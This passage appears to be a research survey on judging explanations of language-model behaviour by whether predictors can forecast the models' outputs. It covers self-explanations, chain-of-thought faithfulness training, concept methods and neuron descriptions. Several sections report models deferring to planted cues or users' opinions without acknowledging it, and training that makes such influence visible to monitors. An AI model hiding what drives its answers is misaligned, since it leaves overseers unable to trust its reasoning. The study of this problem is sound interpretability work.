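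In their clearest example, a self-driving car's brakes have failed. It can carry on into a concrete barrier, killing four men inside, or swerve and kill four women who are crossing on a red signal. The men and women have the same occupations. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 both chose to carry on, and both said this was because the car should not actively turn towards people. When the researchers swapped the genders, so that carrying on would kill the women, both models chose to swerve.

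This is strong evidence against the explanation, because the principle applies to the second dilemma as directly as to the first, and the models' choice there violates it. The question about the pea and the dollar bill was different, because there the predictor needed a further fact. Both models spared the women in each version, which suggests that gender influenced them. But each model answered each version only once, so chance may have played a part.

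An explanation can also mislead by leaving something out. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white, never-married female manager earned more than $50,000, and described her occupation as the dominant factor. It reversed its answer for a Black, divorced woman with the same job, though its explanation had mentioned neither race nor marital status. Because both features changed, we cannot tell whether race, marital status, or both mattered.

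Mayne and colleagues looked for a pattern in such cases that would suggest models hide their use of sensitive features, and mostly found none. In the income task, highly misleading explanations were no more common when a person's race, sex or age had changed. They were more common when education or occupation had changed and, in the cancer task, when radiation therapy had changed. The models seem to have had more trouble describing how they used these ordinary features.

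The gains also varied widely between datasets. The normalized gain was 43 per cent for diabetes and only 6 per cent for Moral Machines, where all the Gemma models and the two smallest Qwen models had negative scores. Gemma 3 12B scored −30 per cent on Moral Machines, although its normalized gain over all the datasets was 34 per cent.

### Odd behaviour in real conversations

In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (August 2026) reported much less encouraging results from a research programme at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude. They wanted to test explanations of things models do unprompted, mostly in real conversations with users. Their system, CHIVE, samples 30 responses to each prompt, and Claude Opus 4.6 looks for unexpected behaviour in them. Claude then makes various edits to the prompt and measures how often the behaviour occurs after each one.

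In one conversation, a user asked Gemma 3 27B to explain some code that contained this function:

randomNum(max, min) = floor(random × max) + min

Here "random" is a number from 0 up to but not including 1, so randomNum(10, 2) returns a whole number from 2 to 11. Gemma got the range wrong in 26 of 30 responses, typically giving 2 to 9. When Claude renamed the parameters "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30. Gemma had apparently taken "max" to mean the highest possible result because of its name.

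Each such experiment yields a claim for a predictor to judge, for example that renaming the parameters would change how often the mistake occurs by at least 30 percentage points. A claim counts as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and as false if it was at most 15. About half the claims are true. The false ones are plausible because they come from edits that Claude thought worth trying.

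Karvonen and colleagues first tested three tools that translate a model's internal signals into words. Predictors could consult a tool up to five times before judging a claim. The researchers scored each predictor by the probability that it rated a random true claim above a random false one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For claims about Gemma, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.814 from the conversation alone and between 0.808 and 0.812 with the tools. The tools didn't improve GPT-5.5's score either. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell from 0.793 to 0.654 with one of the tools.

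The tools often described both the feature that Claude had edited and the behaviour, but almost never a causal link between them. One tool described such a link for 3 of 479 true claims. In one case, Gemma had to look up a streaming channel that the user had not named. It used "xqc", a famous streamer's name, which it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated function. The tool's output was full of references to famous streamers, so the predictor wrongly concluded that Gemma had chosen from among them. As in the barometer problem, the concept accompanied the behaviour without producing it.

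Karvonen and colleagues then asked Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B to explain why they had behaved as they did, and gave these explanations to five predictors, from the small Gemma 3 12B to Claude Opus 4.8. The explanations did not improve the predictions.

They next trained both models on the findings of CHIVE's investigations, about 21,800 for the smaller model and 33,900 for the larger. The trained models' explanations helped the weakest predictors but made the strongest ones worse. The researchers attribute this to explanations that were confident and specific but often wrong. A strong predictor already judged most claims well from the conversation, so trusting a wrong explanation was more likely to replace a correct judgment with an incorrect one.

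A separate experiment supports this account. The researchers showed Qwen3-8B posts in which a user described a quarrel and gave an opinion about who was to blame, then asked the model why it had agreed. Before training, it almost never mentioned the user's opinion. After training, it cited the opinion as the reason in 84 per cent of cases where the opinion had changed its answer and in 82 per cent of cases where it had not, so it had not learned to tell the two kinds of case apart.

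### Do the tasks explain the difference?

Karvonen and colleagues suggest that their result differs from Mayne and colleagues' because the two studies used different tasks. One had models explain classifications of structured records, and the other had them explain odd behaviour and mistakes in open-ended conversations. The published results provide a rough test of this suggestion because they rule out some other explanations.

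The choice of task model does not explain the difference between the two studies, since both used Qwen3-8B. Its explanations raised accuracy from 72 to 80 per cent on the records but had no effect on the conversations. Qwen3-8B could reason before answering only in the first study, but the Gemma models' explanations also helped in that study, even though those models could not reason before answering.

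Stronger predictors gain less from explanations. In the study of records, they raised the scores of the three weaker predictors by 11 to 12 points and those of the two stronger ones by about 5. But 5 points is still a clear gain, and in the study of conversations even the weak predictors did not benefit from untrained models' explanations.

Results within the study of records suggest that the choice of task matters. Besides the low score on traffic dilemmas, Mayne and colleagues tested written questions about social stereotypes, such as whether a professor or a truck driver in a short story is incompetent. The normalized gain was 9 per cent for Qwen 3 32B and 3 per cent for Gemma 3 27B, compared with about 35 per cent for each on the main datasets. Gains were therefore much smaller on the tasks that didn't use records, but both of these tasks also involve moral or social judgement, so the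 subject may matter more than the format.

Records are probably easier to explain because they have few features that can change. Each has between 8 and 13, the model had to list the important ones, and the test altered at most two. An explanation that lists five of them has a good chance of including whatever changed. In a conversation, nearly anything could be the cause, and few people would think to mention the names of a function's parameters.

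The selection of cases also differs. Karvonen and colleagues kept only behaviour that Claude rated as surprising, so they left out the ordinary answers for which a model's obvious reason is also the true one. Their suggestion about the tasks therefore holds up, but it groups several differences together. Testing self-explanations of ordinary answers from the same conversations would show how much of the failure comes from selecting surprising behaviour.

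### Attributions put into words

The kind of explanation also matters, even when the task stays the same. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compared feature attributions with self-explanations. Three small open-weight models answered questions about Wikipedia passages. The predictor, GPT-5 mini, saw the passage, a question and the model's answer, and had to predict the model's answer to another question about the same passage. The experiment used 1,204 such pairs of questions.

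Hong and Roth computed attributions by altering parts of the passage and measuring the effect on the answer. They put the most influential parts into a fixed sentence, such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences", or had a language model phrase them more fluently. The table shows how many percentage points each explanation added to the share of answers that the predictor matched exactly.

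| Explanation | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| Most influential sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Influential sentence and words | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Self-explanation after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Attribution in fluent prose | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Most influential words only | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

Single words did not help prediction, much as word weights from film reviews were little help to Hase and Bansal's students. Fluent explanations that a language model wrote from the same selected evidence also added little. A quotation from the passage helped several times more than an explanation the model itself wrote after the fact.

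Chains of thought did best by a wide margin, whereas Chen and colleagues had found no clear difference between chains of thought and justifications written after the answer. The large gain may have less to do with the model than it seems. In one example, the predictor first predicted that the model would say the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded in 1890. After reading in the chain of thought that the passage mentions only an Office of *Western* Medicine, the predictor correctly changed its forecast to "no answer". This information was about the passage, which the predictor could already read.

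Hong and Roth checked this by using one model's chain of thought to predict other models' answers. Llama's reasoning added 24.0 points when the predictor forecast Llama's answers and 18.2 on average for the other models' answers. About three quarters of the benefit therefore did not depend on whose reasoning it was, much like the calculus lessons that Mills and colleagues imagined. The remaining 5.8 points may reflect something about Llama, or its answers may simply have been easier to predict.

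### Training models to make their reasoning predictive

Once a program can score explanations, developers can train models to produce explanations that score higher. Hase and Potts (2026) did this for chains of thought in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*. In their main experiments, they added a cue to two-option questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours one of the answers. These cues made gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, change its answer on 35 per cent of general-knowledge questions, usually without acknowledging the cue's influence.

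The training has four steps, which the researchers repeat for up to six rounds:

1. The task model answers each question with the cue and without it.
2. A predictor reads the version with the cue and must say how the model answers without it. It tries once with the model's reasoning in view and once with only its answer.
3. If the reasoning leads to a wrong prediction, the task model rewrites it to state the cue's influence openly. It makes up to ten attempts, until the predictor gets the answer right.
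4. Training then makes the successful reasoning more likely and the failed reasoning less likely.

For a question x, let r⁺ and y⁺ be successful reasoning and its answer, and r⁻ and y⁻ failed reasoning and its answer. The quantity that training reduces is

L = −R log p(r⁺, y⁺ | x) − 0.4 R log(1 − p(r⁻, y⁻ | x) + ε)

where p is the probability that the model gives to a response and ε is a tiny number that keeps the logarithm finite. R weights each example by whether the reasoning helped or harmed the predictor, compared with seeing the answer alone. The model gets no reward for ignoring the cue. It may go on deferring to professors as long as its reasoning reveals this.

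Hase and Potts measured the result with a score that combines two rates:

G-mean = √(recall × specificity)

Recall is the share of cue-driven answers that the predictor identified as cue-driven, and specificity is the share of other answers that it identified as not cue-driven. A model scores zero if it never reports following a cue or always does. Training raised the score by 31 to 48 points on four datasets. On a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, recall rose from 12 to 87 per cent, while the predictor wrongly flagged fewer than 3 per cent of the other answers. Describing the test in a model's instructions also raised the score, but training led to a score 25 points higher than the best such instructions did.

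The trained model's reasoning is much more explicit about what influences its answers. In one question, a woman asks whether she was wrong to eat her husband's last doughnut, and the user suggests that she was not. Before training, gpt-oss-120b agreed, and its reasoning mentioned the user's view but not its effect on the answer. After training, the model gave the same answer, but it first reasoned that most people would disapprove and then added, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective". A reader can now tell that it would have answered differently without the suggestion.

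The gains were far smaller when a language model wrote more varied test questions, for example by asking about the least of something instead of the most. Predictors improved by about 2 points overall and not at all on general-knowledge questions.

These small gains also show a problem with rewarding the score. On everyday moral questions and questions about law, the predictor improved as it did elsewhere, but so did a predictor that saw only the model's answer. The model had become more consistent, but its reasoning was no more informative. A bank could likewise make its loan model perfectly predictable by training it to refuse everyone. Hempel took the event to be explained as given, but training can change a model's behaviour to fit its explanations. Hase and Potts could detect this only because they had kept the predictor that saw no reasoning.

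With planted cues, that predictor's accuracy stayed about the same, so the improvement did come from the reasoning. The model probably learned to mention a particular kind of influence, which is useful to anyone monitoring for it but reveals little about the rest of the model's reasoning. Its low rate of false alarms shows that it did not just learn to report a cue every time. It also did well on cues it had never seen, and a smaller model trained on general-knowledge questions improved by 28 to 47 points on three other datasets. But a general habit of reporting what influenced it should carry over to cues against an answer, such as a note marking an option as incorrect. Training raised the score on those cues only from 53 to 57, compared with a rise from 34 to 72 for cues in favour. Hase and Potts also saw no transfer between the planted cues and the varied questions.

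Training can also raise predictive accuracy without producing any explanation. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether a given edit would change their behaviour. Without giving reasons, both improved greatly and came close to Claude Opus 4.8 on new conversations. The researchers also tested for self-knowledge by training a Llama model on the same examples of Qwen3-8B's behaviour. It predicted Qwen as well as Qwen predicted itself, and the reverse test gave the same result. This makes privileged knowledge a less likely source of the small advantage of self-explanations on records, though it does not contradict that advantage, because the two tests measure different things.

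A further experiment added a penalty for drifting from Qwen3-8B's original behaviour on ordinary conversations. This nearly stopped the drift, so the model was still predicting itself, not a version altered by training. The penalty did not improve its predictions. But it could help when developers reward explanations, because a model that cannot change its answers can raise its score only by changing its explanations.

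## Whether machine predictors use the explanations

A language model can sometimes predict another model's answer without an explanation, by answering the question itself and assuming the other model would answer the same way. Measuring the gain over a control that sees no explanations removes this advantage from the result. But a small gain could mean either that the explanation contained little useful information or that the predictor made little use of it.

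### How ConSim scores concepts

Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) developed *ConSim* to compare methods that explain text classifiers through concepts. One of their classifiers predicts a person's profession from a short biography. A concept is a pattern in the classifier's internal signals, and the researchers describe each pattern by the five words that activate it most strongly. For one concept in the biographies, these words were "attorneys", "attorney", "lawyers", "lawyer" and "counsel".

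The predictor is a language model. In the fullest version of the test, it first reads which concepts count for or against each profession. It then studies 20 biographies with the classifier's outputs and the concepts behind each output. Finally, it predicts the classifier's outputs for 20 new biographies, for which it sees no explanations. The researchers chose the texts so that the classifier was right on half of them, as Hase and Bansal had done.

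A machine predictor makes this test cheap to run. GPT-4o-mini completed more than 24,000 versions for about $7, less than Hase and Bansal paid one student for half an hour. The researchers repeated part of the experiment with two Gemini models, and the methods ranked similarly with all three predictors. Non-negative matrix factorization, which builds up the classifier's signals by adding concepts and never subtracting them, ranked first.

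When GPT-4o-mini saw the real names of the classes, however, explanations made no detectable difference. The researchers suspected that it was taking a shortcut and ignoring the concepts, so they also ran the test with the names hidden ("surgeon" became "Class_0"). Explanations then produced a clear gain.

### Solving the task instead of simulating the model

Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) tested this suspicion in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*. They repeated the ConSim experiment with new classifiers, six datasets and four other language models as predictors, and they added feature attributions and written reasons. They found broadly the same ranking of concept methods, and explanations again had a weak effect when the class names were visible. For three of the predictors, concepts generally raised the score by only one to three percentage points, and written reasons gave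 no reliable improvement. The fourth, Llama 3.1 8B, usually did worse with explanations than without them.

They propose that this is because the predictors mainly solve the classification task themselves, and the explanations change few of their answers. The most striking evidence is that a control given only a description of the task and the names of the classes, with no explanations or examples of the classifier's outputs, scored above 0.7 on several datasets.

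On a balanced test, always giving the true class scores only 0.5. To score 0.7 on 100 texts, a predictor must match 70 outputs. At most 50 of these can be right outputs, so at least 20 must be errors:

20 / 50 = 40 per cent of the classifier's errors

If the predictor matches only 45 of the right outputs, it must match 25 of the errors, or half of them. The control had no information about the classifier's mistakes, so it must often have made the same ones. The same texts probably mislead both models. For example, a surgeon's biography that mostly describes a hospital clinic may look like a physician's to any reader. So a predictor that ignores the classifier won't necessarily score 0.5 on a balanced test.

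On IMDB film reviews, the same habit led to low scores. When shown only the class names, every predictor gave the true label for more than 90 per cent of the reviews. Whatever else they saw, the predictors matched the classifier on only 45 to 53 per cent of the reviews, about what they would score by always giving the true label. Even examples of the classifier's mistakes did not lead them to expect more mistakes of the same kind.

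The predictors' answers also changed little with the prompt. Across the datasets, any two versions led to the same answer 77 to 90 per cent of the time. Instructing the predictors to reproduce the classifier's output, even where it differed from the answer they would otherwise give, generally lowered the scores.

In one comparison, the quality of the concepts did not seem to matter. The classifier had to tell dentists, physicians and surgeons apart. With singular value decomposition (SVD), the main concept for dentists was described by words such as "Scholarship", "Professor" and "Faculty", and was listed as counting against the class. With a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to describe internal signals with few active features, the words were "D.D.S.", "Dentistry" and "teeth", and the concept was listed as counting in favour. The predictor scored 0.712 on average with either method.

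Poché and colleagues accept that the explanations may have contained little that the predictors did not already know, and they do not claim that the predictors left them unused. The dentist example can be read the same way, because a language model hardly needs to learn that the word "teeth" suggests a dentist. When a classifier works as one would expect, a true explanation mostly confirms what a good predictor would assume. Highlights were far more useful to people predicting the outputs of the husky and wolf classifier, which judged animals by the snow behind them. Similarly, Poché and colleagues found the clearest gains on a dataset of emotions whose classes, such as anger and annoyance, are easy to confuse.

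### The dummy explanation that beat every real one

Hiding the class names should force the predictor to rely on what it learns during the test. To check this, Poché and colleagues invented a dummy explanation in which each concept is the name of a class. With the real names visible, it amounts to saying that the classifier answers "surgeon" because of the concept "surgeon". It scored 0.002 higher than no explanation, which was not a significant difference.

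With the class names hidden, the dummy beat every real method. It links "Class_0" to "surgeon", and the predictor can then classify the biographies by itself without learning anything about how the classifier decides. Leakage-adjusted simulatability does not correct for this, because the dummy reveals what the labels mean rather than the answer to any particular item.

The dummy beat the sparse autoencoder, the best real method, by only 0.022 and the control by 0.138, so the sparse autoencoder beat the control by about 0.116. When the class names were visible, no method beat the control by more than about 0.02. Most of the benefit of real concepts in the hidden-name test probably came from the same translation, since a list containing "Dentistry" and "teeth" reveals what a label means almost as well as the word "dentist". Removing the class names from the explanations would not solve the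 problem, because synonyms and related words also reveal them.

This result also shows that the predictors can use explanations, since they improved when an explanation contained information they needed and lacked. The small gains with visible names therefore cannot be due to an inability to use explanations.

### What Poché and colleagues recommend

They want tests to include more of the task model's errors, because a predictor that solves the task and one that simulates the model give different answers only when the model is wrong. If 80 of 100 items were errors, a predictor that always gave the true class would score 0.2, so a high score would be much harder to reach by solving the task.

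Tests with hidden names should include the dummy or a similar baseline, because a method that cannot beat it may only have decoded the labels. Researchers should also use several predictors, prefer capable ones and report the results for each separately. An average over the four in this study would have hidden that explanations made Llama's predictions worse.

Another recommendation is to repeat the test on many samples of texts and report the size of each gain and its statistical significance. With enough repetitions, a gain of one point can be significant but still of little use. Finally, the tasks should be new or difficult, because language models have probably seen the standard datasets in training and have little need for an explanation on easy tasks.

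The study used well-known datasets, a weakness that this last recommendation addresses. Its predictors were also small, with at most about 15 billion parameters, and did not reason before answering. A stronger predictor might make better use of an explanation, but it would also be better at the task without one. The shortcut was less available with Mayne and colleagues' records, where the explanations did help strong predictors.

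### Comparing a trained predictor with people

Even a predictor that uses the explanations may not use them as people do. The 2025 researchers acknowledged that they had no proof that people would rank the concept methods in the same order as machines did. GPT-4 agreed reasonably well with Chen and colleagues' human readers, but the judges in Hong and Roth's study often disagreed with people. Those comparisons concern single answers, whereas for choosing between explanation methods, machines and people would only need to rank the methods alike.

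*Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (Chen, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) tested whether machine predictors use explanations. Its method, SimEvals, trains a small neural network on the information a study participant would see. If the network cannot learn to answer the test questions from a type of explanation, researchers can drop that type before paying for a study with people.

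They compared the network with Hase and Bansal's students on the income records. They also ran a new study where 80 online workers judged whether a model's output would rise if one feature increased. Besides LIME and Anchor, they tested SHAP and a generalized additive model (GAM). SHAP divides the difference between the model's output and its average output among the features, and a GAM adds up a separate curve for each feature. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The network was trained on 16 examples.

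| Question | Explanation | Trained network | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| What will the model output? | LIME | 94.2 | 81.9 |
| | Anchor | 89.2 | 75.8 |
| | None | 82.3 | 70.7 |
| Will the output rise? | LIME | 94.5 | 69.4 |
| | SHAP | 52.5 | 41.4 |
| | GAM | 53.5 | 45.7 |
| | None | 55.6 | 48.6 |

The agreement on the first question is weaker than it looks, partly because the network and the students did different tasks. The network was given LIME's estimate of the model's output for the items it had to predict. Hase and Bansal withheld explanations of the test items in their forward test, and their figures for the records also include a counterfactual test. When Chen, Johnson and colleagues gave the network only LIME's weights, its accuracy with 16 examples fell to 86.3 per cent, below its accuracy with Anchor. LIME's weights gave higher accuracy than Anchor only with 1,000 examples. The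 human ranking is also uncertain, because Anchor's gain among the students was not significant.

The second question provides better evidence, and the mathematics shows why. Each model learned a function of two features, such as

y = (x₁ − a)² − (x₂ − b)² + 30

where a and b are constants that varied from model to model. Suppose b is 12. The output rises with x₂ until x₂ reaches 12 and falls after that. LIME fits a straight line close to the input, and the slope there is −2(x₂ − 12). It is +2 when x₂ is 11 and −2 when x₂ is 13, so the sign of LIME's weight answers the question. SHAP compares the contribution of x₂ with its average. The contribution is −1 at both 11 and 13, and the average over the range of the data is about −8.3, so SHAP gives a score of about +7.3 in both cases. The same score accompanies a rising output and a falling one.

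People who saw LIME did significantly better than every other group, and people who saw SHAP did no better than guessing. Neither a network nor a person can extract information that an explanation lacks, so we should expect them to agree when one explanation contains the answer and another doesn't. The same pattern appeared in a third test, which asked whether a model's training data contained a particular error. SHAP and the GAM helped both the network and people, while LIME helped people much less.

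Chen, Johnson and colleagues warn against using the network's accuracy to predict human accuracy. With LIME, the network's accuracy on the second question was 25 percentage points higher than people's, and the researchers think many workers, but not all, learned how to use the weights. They also advise ignoring small differences between explanations.

### Students that learn from explanations

In *Evaluating Explanations: How much do explanations from the teacher aid students?*, Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020) use explanations only for training. A "student" network learns to imitate a "teacher" network that classifies film reviews. During training, the student also receives the words that an attribution method has highlighted in each review. It then predicts the teacher's outputs on new reviews without highlights, so it cannot read the answer from the highlights.

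The researchers tested this protection with trivial highlights. They marked the first tenth of every review that the teacher labelled positive and the second tenth of every review it labelled negative. These marks would reveal every answer if the student had them during the test. Because it had them only in training, they did not help. One student trained on 1,000 reviews was 82.8 per cent accurate with the marks, down from 91.5 per cent without them.

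Highlights based on the teacher's attention weights raised the same student's accuracy to 93.9 per cent, and integrated gradients raised it to 92.6. With LIME, accuracy was 91.3, slightly below the control. Different students and ways of learning ranked the explanation methods in moderately similar orders, with an average rank correlation of 0.52, where 1 would mean the same order every time.

Pruthi and colleagues also gave one student 600 film reviews in which people had marked the important passages. Training that pushed the student's attention towards those passages raised its accuracy from 75.5 to 81.5 per cent. Training the student to mark the passages itself resulted in an accuracy of 75.2 per cent. The explanations were identical, so a failure to improve can come from the way the predictor learns.

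*Learning to Scaffold* (2022), which builds on this method, states the key assumption that a student with good explanations should learn to simulate the teacher better than one with bad explanations or none. This is close to Hempel's first sub-thesis, but it also requires that the student know how to learn from an explanation.

When Pruthi and colleagues tried a similar test on 30 online workers, the results looked different. Each worker saw 40 reviews with highlights, then predicted the teacher's outputs on 20 more without them. Workers were right 69 per cent of the time after seeing attention highlights, 68 per cent after seeing LIME's, and 75 per cent after seeing randomly chosen highlights. None of these differences was significant, so the study does not show that people and machines rank the methods differently, but it provides no evidence that they agree either.

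*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) uses a trained network in place of human readers because of an "established positive correlation" with human judgements. It cites Pruthi and colleagues as having shown that such a network can approximate simulation by people, but their experiment with people does not support that. Hase and colleagues found only weak item-by-item agreement between their trained predictor's scores and their own.

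Machine tests can disagree with each other. When Hong and Roth compared attributions and self-explanations, they also trained a small student on each model's answers, with and without explanations. They then compared how much the explanations helped the student with how much they had helped the language model that acted as judge. For attributions in fixed sentences, the rank correlation between the two sets of gains was weak or negative. The comparison covers only three models, but it suggests that an explanation that helps a judge predict one answer may not help a student learn the model's general behaviour.

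### What agreement with people would establish

Chen, Johnson and colleagues propose using machines to decide which explanation methods to test on people. The existing comparisons of machine and human rankings are too small to justify this in general. Two random rankings of three conditions agree one time in six, and most human studies are too imprecise to rank methods reliably. A large study in which machines and people ranked 20 methods in nearly the same order would justify using machines this way, at least for similar tasks and readers.

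Agreement would not show how much people gain, as the 25-point difference with LIME demonstrates. It also would not show that the explanations are faithful, because machines and people may benefit from the same flaw. For example, the dummy concepts would probably help a person work out what "Class_0" means, just as they helped the language model. Agreement on existing methods might not hold if developers began training explanations to score well with a machine predictor, since training could favour phrasings that help the machine and confuse people.

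If people and machines made different forecasts, we could not conclude much about the explanation. A machine may work out implications that people miss, but its forecasts are good evidence of what an explanation implies only if they depend on the explanation. Researchers can check this by giving the machine an explanation that describes a rule the task model does not follow. If the machine relies on the explanation, it should start making the wrong forecasts that the rule implies.

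## Predicting neurons and circuits from explanations of them

Researchers also run simulation tests in which the predictor forecasts the activity of one part of a network instead of the network's final answer. The part is often a neuron, a unit that computes a number, called its activation, for each token (a word or piece of a word) the network reads. If someone correctly describes a neuron as responding to days of the week, a reader of that description should be able to predict where in a new text the neuron will be active.

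### Scoring a description by simulation

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used one language model to describe the neurons of another and to test the descriptions. They studied GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters, and took four steps for each neuron:

1. They ran GPT-2 XL on a large sample of text and recorded the neuron's activation at every token.
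2. They showed GPT-4 excerpts where the neuron was most active, and GPT-4 wrote a short description of what the neuron responds to.
3. They gave GPT-4 only the description and some text, and it predicted the activation at each token.
4. They calculated the correlation between the predicted and the real activations.

The score is the correlation between the two sets of numbers. It is 1 if they rise and fall together exactly, and about 0 if they are unrelated.

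Suppose GPT-4 has described a neuron as responding to "days of the week", but the neuron responds to "Wednesday" and not to "Thursday". The real activations on the text "Meet me Wednesday or Thursday" average 2, and the predicted ones average 4.

| Token | Real (a) | Predicted (s) | a − 2 | s − 4 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meet | 0 | 0 | −2 | −4 | 8 |
| me | 0 | 0 | −2 | −4 | 8 |
| Wednesday | 10 | 10 | 8 | 6 | 48 |
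| or | 0 | 0 | −2 | −4 | 8 |
| Thursday | 0 | 10 | −2 | 6 | −12 |

The products add up to 60. The squares of the fourth column add up to 80 and those of the fifth to 120, so

score = 60 / √(80 × 120) ≈ 0.61

The score would have been the same if GPT-4 had predicted 5 for both days, because correlation ignores scale. If the text had been "Meet me Wednesday at noon", the score would have been 1, although the description is just as wrong about Thursday.

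The prediction is roughly a D-N argument, in which the activation follows from a general claim (the description) and a particular fact (the token). But the general claim only extends what GPT-4 saw in some excerpts to the rest of the language, much like the claim that all the figs on a tree are tasteless. In its summary of *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, OpenAI concedes that even high-scoring descriptions could do very poorly on unfamiliar kinds of text, since they are "simply describing a correlation".

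Bills and colleagues also had a stricter test, which Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, describe as the gold standard. It replaces the neuron's real activations with the predicted ones while GPT-2 XL runs, and measures how far the model's output probabilities shift. For comparison, it replaces them with the neuron's average activation:

ablation score = 1 − (shift with predicted activations / shift with average activation)

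If substituting the predicted activations shifts the output by 0.02 and substituting the average shifts it by 0.05, the score is 0.6. This test measures whether the description captures what the rest of the network receives from the neuron. It takes a lot of computation, so Bills and colleagues mostly used the correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute.

### The scores of 2023

OpenAI published descriptions of all 307,200 neurons. Over 1,000 of them scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly, and most of the well-explained neurons were "not very interesting". GPT-4's descriptions were worse than those written by people. According to Atkinson and Feucht, neurons in layer 10 averaged 0.147, and scores fell further for larger models.

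The scores are low partly because many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so no short description fits them. Bills and colleagues searched for combinations of neurons, called directions, that GPT-4 could describe better. In layer 10, these directions had an average score of 0.718. However, the search adjusted each direction to fit GPT-4's predictions, so it directly optimized the score. The same difficulty arose when Hase and Potts rewarded a model for predictable reasoning.

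### New text and swapped activations

The "Wednesday" example is close to a real case. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, found that a neuron that GPT-4 had described with "days of the week" did not respond to "Thursday". They sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 descriptions with scores of at least 0.8 and tested each in two ways. First, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that the description covers, then put these into sentences and checked whether the neuron was active. Second, they searched a large body of text for tokens that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the description covered them.

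On average, the neuron was active on 64 per cent of the strings its description covered, and the description covered 50 per cent of the strings that activated the neuron. The F1 score, which combines these two rates, was 0.56. It was zero when the researchers paired descriptions with random neurons. The descriptions therefore contain real information, but even the best of them miss many activations and wrongly predict others. The original scores did not predict which descriptions would do well on the new test (the correlation was −0.1), but this is weak evidence because all 300 had similar original scores.

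Huang and colleagues also show why a wrong description can score perfectly. Suppose the description is "the years 2000 and 2001" but the neuron responds only to "2000". Bills and colleagues' score used ten excerpts, five that strongly activated the neuron and five at random. If one random excerpt in 1,000 contains "2001", the chance that at least one of the five does is

1 − 0.999⁵ ≈ 0.005

So in about 199 of 200 scorings, the random excerpts will not reveal the error, even though half of what the description implies is false. Boge and Mosig's argument about rival explanations applies here. The descriptions "2000" and "2000 and 2001" make the same predictions on nearly all text, so a test needs to include the rare text where they differ.

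The second experiment tested whether the network uses the concept in the description. Given the prompt "The year after 2023 is", GPT-2 XL should continue with 2024. If a neuron encodes the year, replacing its activation with the one it has for "The year after 2000 is" should make the model answer 2001. Huang and colleagues made such swaps on tasks involving numbers, verb tenses and the capitals of countries, and they also swapped groups of neurons.

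The neurons with the best-scoring descriptions of the relevant concept had about as much effect as randomly chosen ones, and somewhat more on numerical tasks. Neurons whose activations closely followed the relevant tokens had far more effect. In the first layer, the top 20 per cent of these produced about 80 per cent of the effect of swapping the whole layer. But the researchers found no task where swapping one neuron changed the model's behaviour in the expected way.

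OpenAI had said that its descriptions covered only how a neuron depends on the text, not its effects later in the model. The swaps therefore refute the inference that a neuron described with "years" is where the model stores the year, but they don't refute the descriptions as accounts of when neurons are active. On most tasks, using the descriptions to decide which neurons to edit would have worked no better than choosing at random.

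Huang and colleagues also criticise the descriptions as vague, noting that more than 30 per cent contain the phrase "related to". From the description "mentions of pizza and related food items", it is unclear whether the neuron should be active on "mozzarella" or "lasagne". Hempel and Oppenheim's conditions require an explanation to have definite consequences, and this one has none for either word.

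### Detection and fuzzing

Researchers have largely turned from neurons to the features that sparse autoencoders find in a network's internal signals. A sparse autoencoder can have millions of features, so scoring each description has to take little compute. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) replaced the prediction of exact activations with yes-or-no questions. They reasoned that a feature is inactive on nearly all text, so a good description mainly needs to separate the text that activates the feature from the text that doesn't.

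In detection, a language model uses the description to predict which excerpts activate the feature. In fuzzing, some tokens in the excerpts are marked, and the model predicts whether they are the ones that activate the feature. The table gives Paulo and colleagues' estimates of the cost with Llama 70B, an open-weight model, as the scorer. The last column gives the rank correlation between the scores and people's ratings of 81 descriptions.

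| Method | Cost per 100,000 features | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | $3,600 to $18,700 | 0.60 |
| Detection | $588 | 0.59 |
| Fuzzing | $676 | 0.69 |

With so few descriptions, fuzzing's lead over simulation may be due to chance. The stronger arguments for the new methods are their lower cost and their use of text where the feature is inactive. EleutherAI, the research group where Paulo and Mallen work, gives the example of a feature that is active on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word 'stop'" is too broad, but simulation tends to favour it because it covers every case where the feature is active. Detection can penalize it if the inactive excerpts include other uses of "stop". Random excerpts rarely do, which is the same problem as with "2001", and Paulo and colleagues say researchers still need better ways to choose inactive examples.

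They also found that a description written only from the excerpts with the strongest activations was concise but missed many of the weaker ones, whereas one written from excerpts at all levels of activation could become too broad to mean much. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) argues that the strongest activations are not enough, because a neuron's influence on the output is spread fairly evenly across inputs. It therefore describes a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, such as "dog" and "pet", from which a program can calculate its activation.

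Some features are easier to explain by what they do than by what activates them. Paulo and colleagues found one with a detection score of only 0.6 that made the model write words associated with reputation. To score explanations of this kind, they changed a feature while the model wrote and measured how much more probable the altered text made the description. Features with low fuzzing scores tended to do slightly better on this test. A failure to predict when part of a model is active may therefore mean that its effects should have been explained instead.

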